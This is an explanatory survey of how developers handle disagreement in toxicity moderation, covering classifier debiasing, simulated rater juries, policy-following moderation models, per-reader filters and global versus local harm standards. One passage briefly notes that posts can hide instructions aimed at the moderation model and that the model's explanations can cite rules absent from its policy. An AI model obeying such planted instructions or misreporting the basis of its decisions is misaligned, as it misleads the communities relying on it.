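People who speak the same dialect want different things from an assistant, and members of the same community disagree about the same slur. Developers can respond by correcting a classifier's known mistakes, recording who disagreed, or letting communities and individual readers set their own rules, and each approach changes who makes the final decision.

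### Correcting labels and classifiers

The most modest remedy keeps one standard and tries to remove its mistakes about particular groups. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues tried several ways of doing this on 86,000 tweets. The tweets came from the larger of the two collections in which Sap and colleagues had earlier found bias against African-American English (AAE).

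One method trains two models together. The first receives only a suspect feature, such as the number of swear words in a tweet, while the second receives the whole tweet. Training optimises their combined prediction, so the second model improves it little by learning what the first has already learned. The researchers then discard the first model and hope that the second relies less on swear words. Another method trains a classifier on only the third of the tweets that were hardest for an earlier classifier to learn, because easy tweets can often be labelled from a single word.

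The table shows overall accuracy and the share of harmless tweets with certain words that each classifier flagged.

| Method | Accuracy | Flagged, identity mentions | Flagged, swear words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 94.2% | 10.2% | 64.7% |
| Two models, aimed at swear words | 89.7% | 14.0% | 43.7% |
| Hardest third of the tweets | 94.5% | 6.3% | 62.0% |

The two-model method made the classifier less likely to label swearing as toxic, but it also lowered accuracy and led to more errors on identity mentions. Training on the hardest tweets cut errors on identity mentions by more than a third without lowering accuracy, but hardly changed how the classifier labelled swearing.

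Dialect bias was harder to correct. The uncorrected classifier flagged 16.8 per cent of harmless tweets in African American English. A two-model version aimed at dialect reduced this to 16.1 per cent, and training on the hardest tweets reduced it to 13.7 per cent. Zhou and colleagues also ran the classifiers on 12,000 tweets by people who had reported their race. The uncorrected classifier flagged 12.6 per cent of tweets by African Americans and 7.2 per cent of tweets by white people. Training on the hardest tweets lowered both figures by about one percentage point, so the ratio between them rose slightly.

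Changing the labels worked better. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3 translate AAE tweets labelled as toxic into White-aligned English. If a classifier rated the translation as harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. A classifier trained on the new labels flagged 12.7 per cent of harmless AAE tweets. It flagged 10.6 per cent of tweets by African Americans, compared with 6.9 per cent of those by white people.

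This helps explain why the other methods achieved so little. They change how a classifier learns from labels but can't detect wrong labels. Relabelling also helped only partly, perhaps because it changed just 12 per cent of the suspect labels and relied on a classifier trained on the same raters' labels.

Relabelling also requires deciding which labels are mistakes. In one tweet, GPT-3 replaced a form of the n-word with "guy", and the tweet's label changed to harmless. People who object to any use of the n-word would say that GPT-3 had removed what made the tweet toxic. Zhou and colleagues agreed with 84 per cent of 50 sampled changes, but they warn against using the method in practice and recommend recruiting AAE speakers as raters instead. In *ModelCitizens*, insiders' labels produced a slightly better classifier, though insiders also disagree with one another.

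There was little data on reclaimed slurs. The published error rates suggest that the test set contained only about 14 harmless tweets with slurs or similar words, and that the uncorrected classifier flagged 12 of them.

### Simulated juries

A developer can also keep raters' individual judgements instead of merging them into one label. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, did this with 107,620 comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280, on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Their model, which works much like a film recommendation system, learns from a comment's text, a rater's other ratings and the groups the rater belongs to, and predicts how that rater would judge a new comment.

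The developer chooses the make-up of a 12-person jury, for example six women and six men. The program randomly draws raters who fit, predicts their ratings of a comment and takes the average. It repeats this with 100 juries and uses the median of the averages. The comment counts as toxic if that median is at least 1.

Suppose somebody posts, "Funny how the shoplifters on the news always look the same." Black raters take it as a remark about Black people. The model predicts an average rating of 2.1 from them and 0.6 from everyone else, so two juries would reach opposite verdicts.

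| Black jurors | Other jurors | Average rating | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | (2 × 2.1 + 10 × 0.6) / 12 = 0.85 | Harmless |
| 6 | 6 | (6 × 2.1 + 6 × 0.6) / 12 = 1.35 | Toxic |

A single seat can decide the matter. With three Black jurors the average is 0.98, and with four it is 1.10.

The jury model predicted individual ratings much better than an ordinary classifier, which was wrong by an average of 0.90 points overall and 1.12 for Black raters. A version of the jury model that used only raters' group memberships was wrong by 0.81 points on average. The full version, which also learned from each person's own ratings, reduced the average error to 0.61 points overall and 0.65 for Black raters. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about the individual rather than the group, which fits the large disagreements within countries and communities.

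Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform. In the 16 juries they analysed, the proportion of non-white members was 2.9 times that in the pool of raters, which was 74 per cent white. On average, these juries reversed 13.6 per cent of an ordinary classifier's verdicts, mostly on comments the original raters had disagreed on more than usual. The researchers didn't compare the moderators' juries with a simulated jury of typical raters, so some of these reversals may be due to the different model rather than who sat on the juries.

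The model predicts each juror's judgement separately and shows how jurors differ, so choosing them by group does not treat the group as unanimous. But whoever assigns the seats has great power. In a town where most people resent Roma residents, an official could fill all 12 seats with people who share that resentment, and the jury would approve insults against Roma. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. They want platforms to publish the composition of their juries so that users can challenge it. They also warn that a platform might blame the jury for decisions that are the platform's responsibility.

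Simulating gay jurors also creates a privacy risk, because the developer needs to know which raters are gay, and somebody might recover this information from the dataset or the model. Even with this information, the simulated jurors' verdict on a post with the f-slur can't reflect whether a friend or a stranger wrote it.

### Policies that communities write

Few communities can collect thousands of ratings, but most can write down their rules. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents an OpenAI moderation model that follows whatever written policy a developer gives it. OpenAI published the weights, so anyone can run it. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes another open model that accepts a policy in free text.

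Suppose a member of a queer book club writes, "See you tonight, my darling f-slurs", using the actual word. The club's policy allows members to use reclaimed slurs affectionately but not as insults, while a school's policy bans every slur. Given the relevant policy, the same model could correctly keep the post on the club's forum and remove it from the school's. The school could later change its rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

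OpenAI tested how well its gpt-oss-safeguard models follow policies by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it matched the expected label for every policy. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the results of this test and results on two public datasets.

| Model | All policies correct | F1, OpenAI's 2022 dataset | F1, ToxicChat |
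|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |

A score of 46.3 per cent can reflect much higher accuracy on each policy. For example, a model that judged each of six policies correctly 88 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get all six right only 46 per cent of the time. But the test used OpenAI's own expected labels, so it can't show whether the book club would accept the model's reading of its policy.

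OpenAI notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the model, and that the model is too slow and expensive to check everything on a large platform. Its tests in 14 languages used general knowledge questions instead of moderation tasks, so they give little indication of how the model would apply a policy to Yoruba or Bengali posts. The model also outputs an explanation of its decisions, but the explanation can refer to rules that aren't in the policy, so it is an unreliable basis for an appeal.

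Stronger evidence comes from the social network Bluesky. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose models Bluesky's written guidelines and more detailed rules from a company that supplies some of Bluesky's automatic moderation. They tested the models on a random sample of 1,000 posts, of which they had judged 2.7 per cent to be unsafe. Bluesky's existing system flagged no safe posts, but it caught only 12 per cent of the unsafe ones. Google's Gemini 3.5 caught 67 per cent, and 55 per cent of the posts it flagged were unsafe. Its F1 was 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's system.

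These figures depend on fewer than 30 unsafe posts. Six of the nine main labels concern sexual content, graphic content or self-harm, so a model could score well overall but still judge insults poorly. Majumdar and colleagues did not test whether the models made more mistakes about particular groups.

A community can also supply past decisions instead of rules. Giving Gemini ten typical examples for each label worked almost as well as giving it the written policy, with an F1 of 0.59, but cost nearly three times as much. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that stores past cases in a library and labels a new post by a vote among the most similar ones. Moderators can change the system's behaviour by editing the library. A change of policy altered the labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts in the paper's collection.

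*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) argues that writing the policy gives a community less control than it seems to. A commercial model follows its developer's instructions before those of its users, so if the developer forbids slurs, the model may ignore the book club's exception. Posts can also hide instructions to the model. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard-120b as a chatbot, which isn't its intended use, the model resisted one such trick 73 per cent of the time. Running an open model avoids the developer's hidden instructions, but not the behaviour the model learned in training. For example, when Chance and Chang allowed reclaimed slurs in ShieldGemma's policy, the model also became more lenient towards abuse.

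Neumann and colleagues also worry about how automated moderation affects a community. Moderators learn the community's norms by discussing difficult cases, and members can appeal to the moderators. If a model makes the decisions, the moderators lose practice and may start rewording their rules to suit the model. Neumann and colleagues therefore want models to assist human moderators, not replace them. They offer no measurements to support their argument, and their objection is weaker for communities that have no moderators.

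Communities also might not write the policies themselves. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) provides ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard. These save small developers a lot of work, but if thousands of them adopt the same text, one company's standard will again apply to most of their users.

### Settings for a single reader

Individual settings mean a community doesn't have to agree on one standard. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, built a browser extension that changes posts only for the person using it. The reader describes in ordinary language what they want to avoid. A model checks each post for a match and predicts which few changes would suit that reader best, such as blurring a phrase, rewriting a sentence or covering the text with a warning. The extension tries each one separately, a model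 scores the results, and the reader sees the best version. A small badge marks every altered post, and readers can click to see the original.

Fifteen people tried the tool on Reddit for about an hour each. They reported feeling more in control, and several liked being able to avoid a post without reporting its author. One participant had filters for antisemitism and xenophobia. Others wanted to avoid posts related to phobias, reminders of trauma or television spoilers, so the study is more informative about personal distress than about abuse of social groups. It had no comparison group and relied on participants' own accounts of the tool.

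Rewriting failed when the whole post was about the unwanted subject, because nothing useful remained. In a second study with 12 of the participants, one said that blurred text "makes me want to know more". Some people also feared creating an echo chamber. A rewriting model trained mostly on standard English could also turn a post in AAE into White-aligned English while removing an insult, a risk that Rashed and Jahanbakhsh didn't test.

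Personal settings solve only part of the problem in Jeremy Waldron's example of a sign telling people not to serve Muslims. A Muslim father could hide the sign from himself, but his neighbours would still see it and might act on it. Settings also put the work of avoiding abuse on its targets.

These settings could reduce an assistant's needless refusals. The Black novelist could allow slurs in fiction while a teacher blocks them for a class, and neither would need to prove their identity. But a setting can't add knowledge that the model didn't gain in training. If a filter removed most African American English (AAE) from the training data, allowing AAE in the settings won't make the model good at it.

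### A common minimum with local rules above it

People in different countries agree more about threats and child exploitation than about rude language, so a company could compromise by enforcing a few rules everywhere and letting communities add their own. This is one form of pluralistic alignment, the attempt to make AI systems serve people with conflicting values.

For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) had native speakers of eight languages write 7,419 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The speakers labelled each harm "global" if people everywhere would recognise it, or "local" if recognising it required knowledge of a culture or its history. A question about how many detergent capsules would be fatal was global. "Why shouldn't the Badjao be educated?" was local, because outsiders may not know that the Badjao are an indigenous people in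 the Philippines whom the education system has left out. About a third of all prompts were local, with the share ranging from 19 per cent in Arabic to 49 per cent in Filipino.

The researchers then trained a model with 8 billion weights on safer answers in six of the languages, using only global prompts, only local ones or both. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the model's answers harmful. The figures for the original model are derived from the reported reductions.

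| Prompts used in training | Harmful answers, local prompts | Harmful answers, global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | about 26% | about 36% |
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on global harms also reduced local ones, so a common minimum standard may also help protect communities from harms it doesn't list. Surprisingly, training on local harms alone reduced both kinds the most, and the researchers don't know why. In French, however, training on both kinds reduced harm overall but made local harms more common.

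These percentages are probably too low. Native speakers rated 30.5 per cent of a sample of answers from the model trained on both kinds as harmful, while GPT-4 rated 14.4 per cent as harmful. They also rated the original model about twice as harmful as GPT-4 did, so the improvement seems real. The model is now outdated. Aakanksha and colleagues did not check whether training made it refuse harmless questions about groups such as the Badjao. They also produced one model for all six languages and didn't let any community set its own rules.

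Local rules can leave minorities unprotected. In the Badjao example, a rule written by the majority in the Philippines might not treat contempt for the group as harmful. Local rules can also ban too much. A forum whose members disapprove of same-sex marriage could ban "My husband and I adopted our son today", and a minimum that only lists forbidden content wouldn't prevent this. To protect local minorities, the minimum would also have to list what communities may not remove, such as ordinary statements about one's own identity.

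Some communities would reject that protection, so even a short list of minimum protections has to be imposed on some people. The law does not settle what the minimum should be. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh assume that platforms will still remove clearly illegal content for everyone, but criticising a king is illegal in Thailand and legal in Britain. International human rights standards are a better starting point because they restrict governments as well as speakers, although they also need interpretation.

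Local rules suit a model's output better than its training data, because one dataset usually serves users in every country. A developer could therefore filter the training data only by the common minimum and apply local rules to what the model writes.

### Whether less abuse must mean more suppression

Raising a toxicity classifier's threshold flags less harmless text but misses more toxic text. Suppose a classifier gives a death threat a score of 0.9, "I'm a gay man" 0.6, a veiled insult 0.5 and a recipe 0.1. A threshold of 0.45 catches the insult but also flags "I'm a gay man". A threshold of 0.65 allows that sentence but misses the insult. No threshold classifies all four correctly, because the harmless sentence "I'm a gay man" scores higher than the insult.

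A better classifier can reduce both errors. If it lowers the score of "I'm a gay man" to 0.2 and leaves the others unchanged, a threshold of 0.45 separates all the toxic examples from the harmless ones.

In Zhou and colleagues' study, training a classifier on the tweets that were hardest to classify made it less likely to wrongly flag mentions of identity groups as toxic, without lowering its accuracy. Their attempt to make a classifier tolerate swearing looks more like a change in the threshold for labelling a tweet toxic than an improvement in the classifier.

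Majumdar and colleagues ran Meta's Llama Guard 4 on the 1,000 random Bluesky posts, first with its own list of harms and then with Bluesky's policy. With its own list, it flagged about 115 posts, of which about 10 were unsafe. With Bluesky's policy, it flagged about 75, of which about 12 were unsafe. Switching to Bluesky's policy therefore reduced false alarms from about 105 to 63 without causing the model to miss more unsafe posts, so in this test, less suppression did not mean letting more abuse through. The model was still a poor moderator, since about five in six of its flags were wrong.

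This kind of progress depends on knowing which answers are right. When two models disagreed about whether a Bluesky post was rude or acceptable, two of the researchers independently judged which decision was better, with the option of choosing both or neither. They agreed only 40 per cent of the time. If people don't agree on the correct answer for such posts, more training data can't bring a classifier closer to it.

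Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which a toxicity classifier scored 0.95 on a measure of how reliably it ranks toxic comments above harmless ones. The same classifier scored only 0.73 when the researchers stopped treating the judgements of raters outside the majority as mistakes.

Their own data can be used to estimate the best result that a single verdict for everyone could achieve. Let *q* be the share of people who consider a comment toxic. The best verdict follows the majority, so it goes against the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*. Two people chosen at random disagree with probability

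2*q*(1 − *q*)

In Gordon and colleagues' collection, two raters of the same comment disagreed 35.9 per cent of the time. If all comments were equally divisive, each would split raters about 23.5 per cent to 76.5 per cent, because 2 × 0.235 × 0.765 is about 0.36. Even a perfect classifier, which always matched the majority, would then contradict about 23.5 per cent of people's judgements. If some comments are more divisive than others, the figure is higher, up to 35.9 per cent.

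Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness or missing context, and better instructions and more information could reduce it. The rest would remain no matter how good the classifier became. A majority verdict minimises the number of people who disagree with the result, but those people may all belong to the same small group. Giving that group more seats on the jury would lead to verdicts that fewer of its members disagree with, although more people overall would disagree.

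Personal settings can do better than any single verdict because two readers can get different answers about the same post.
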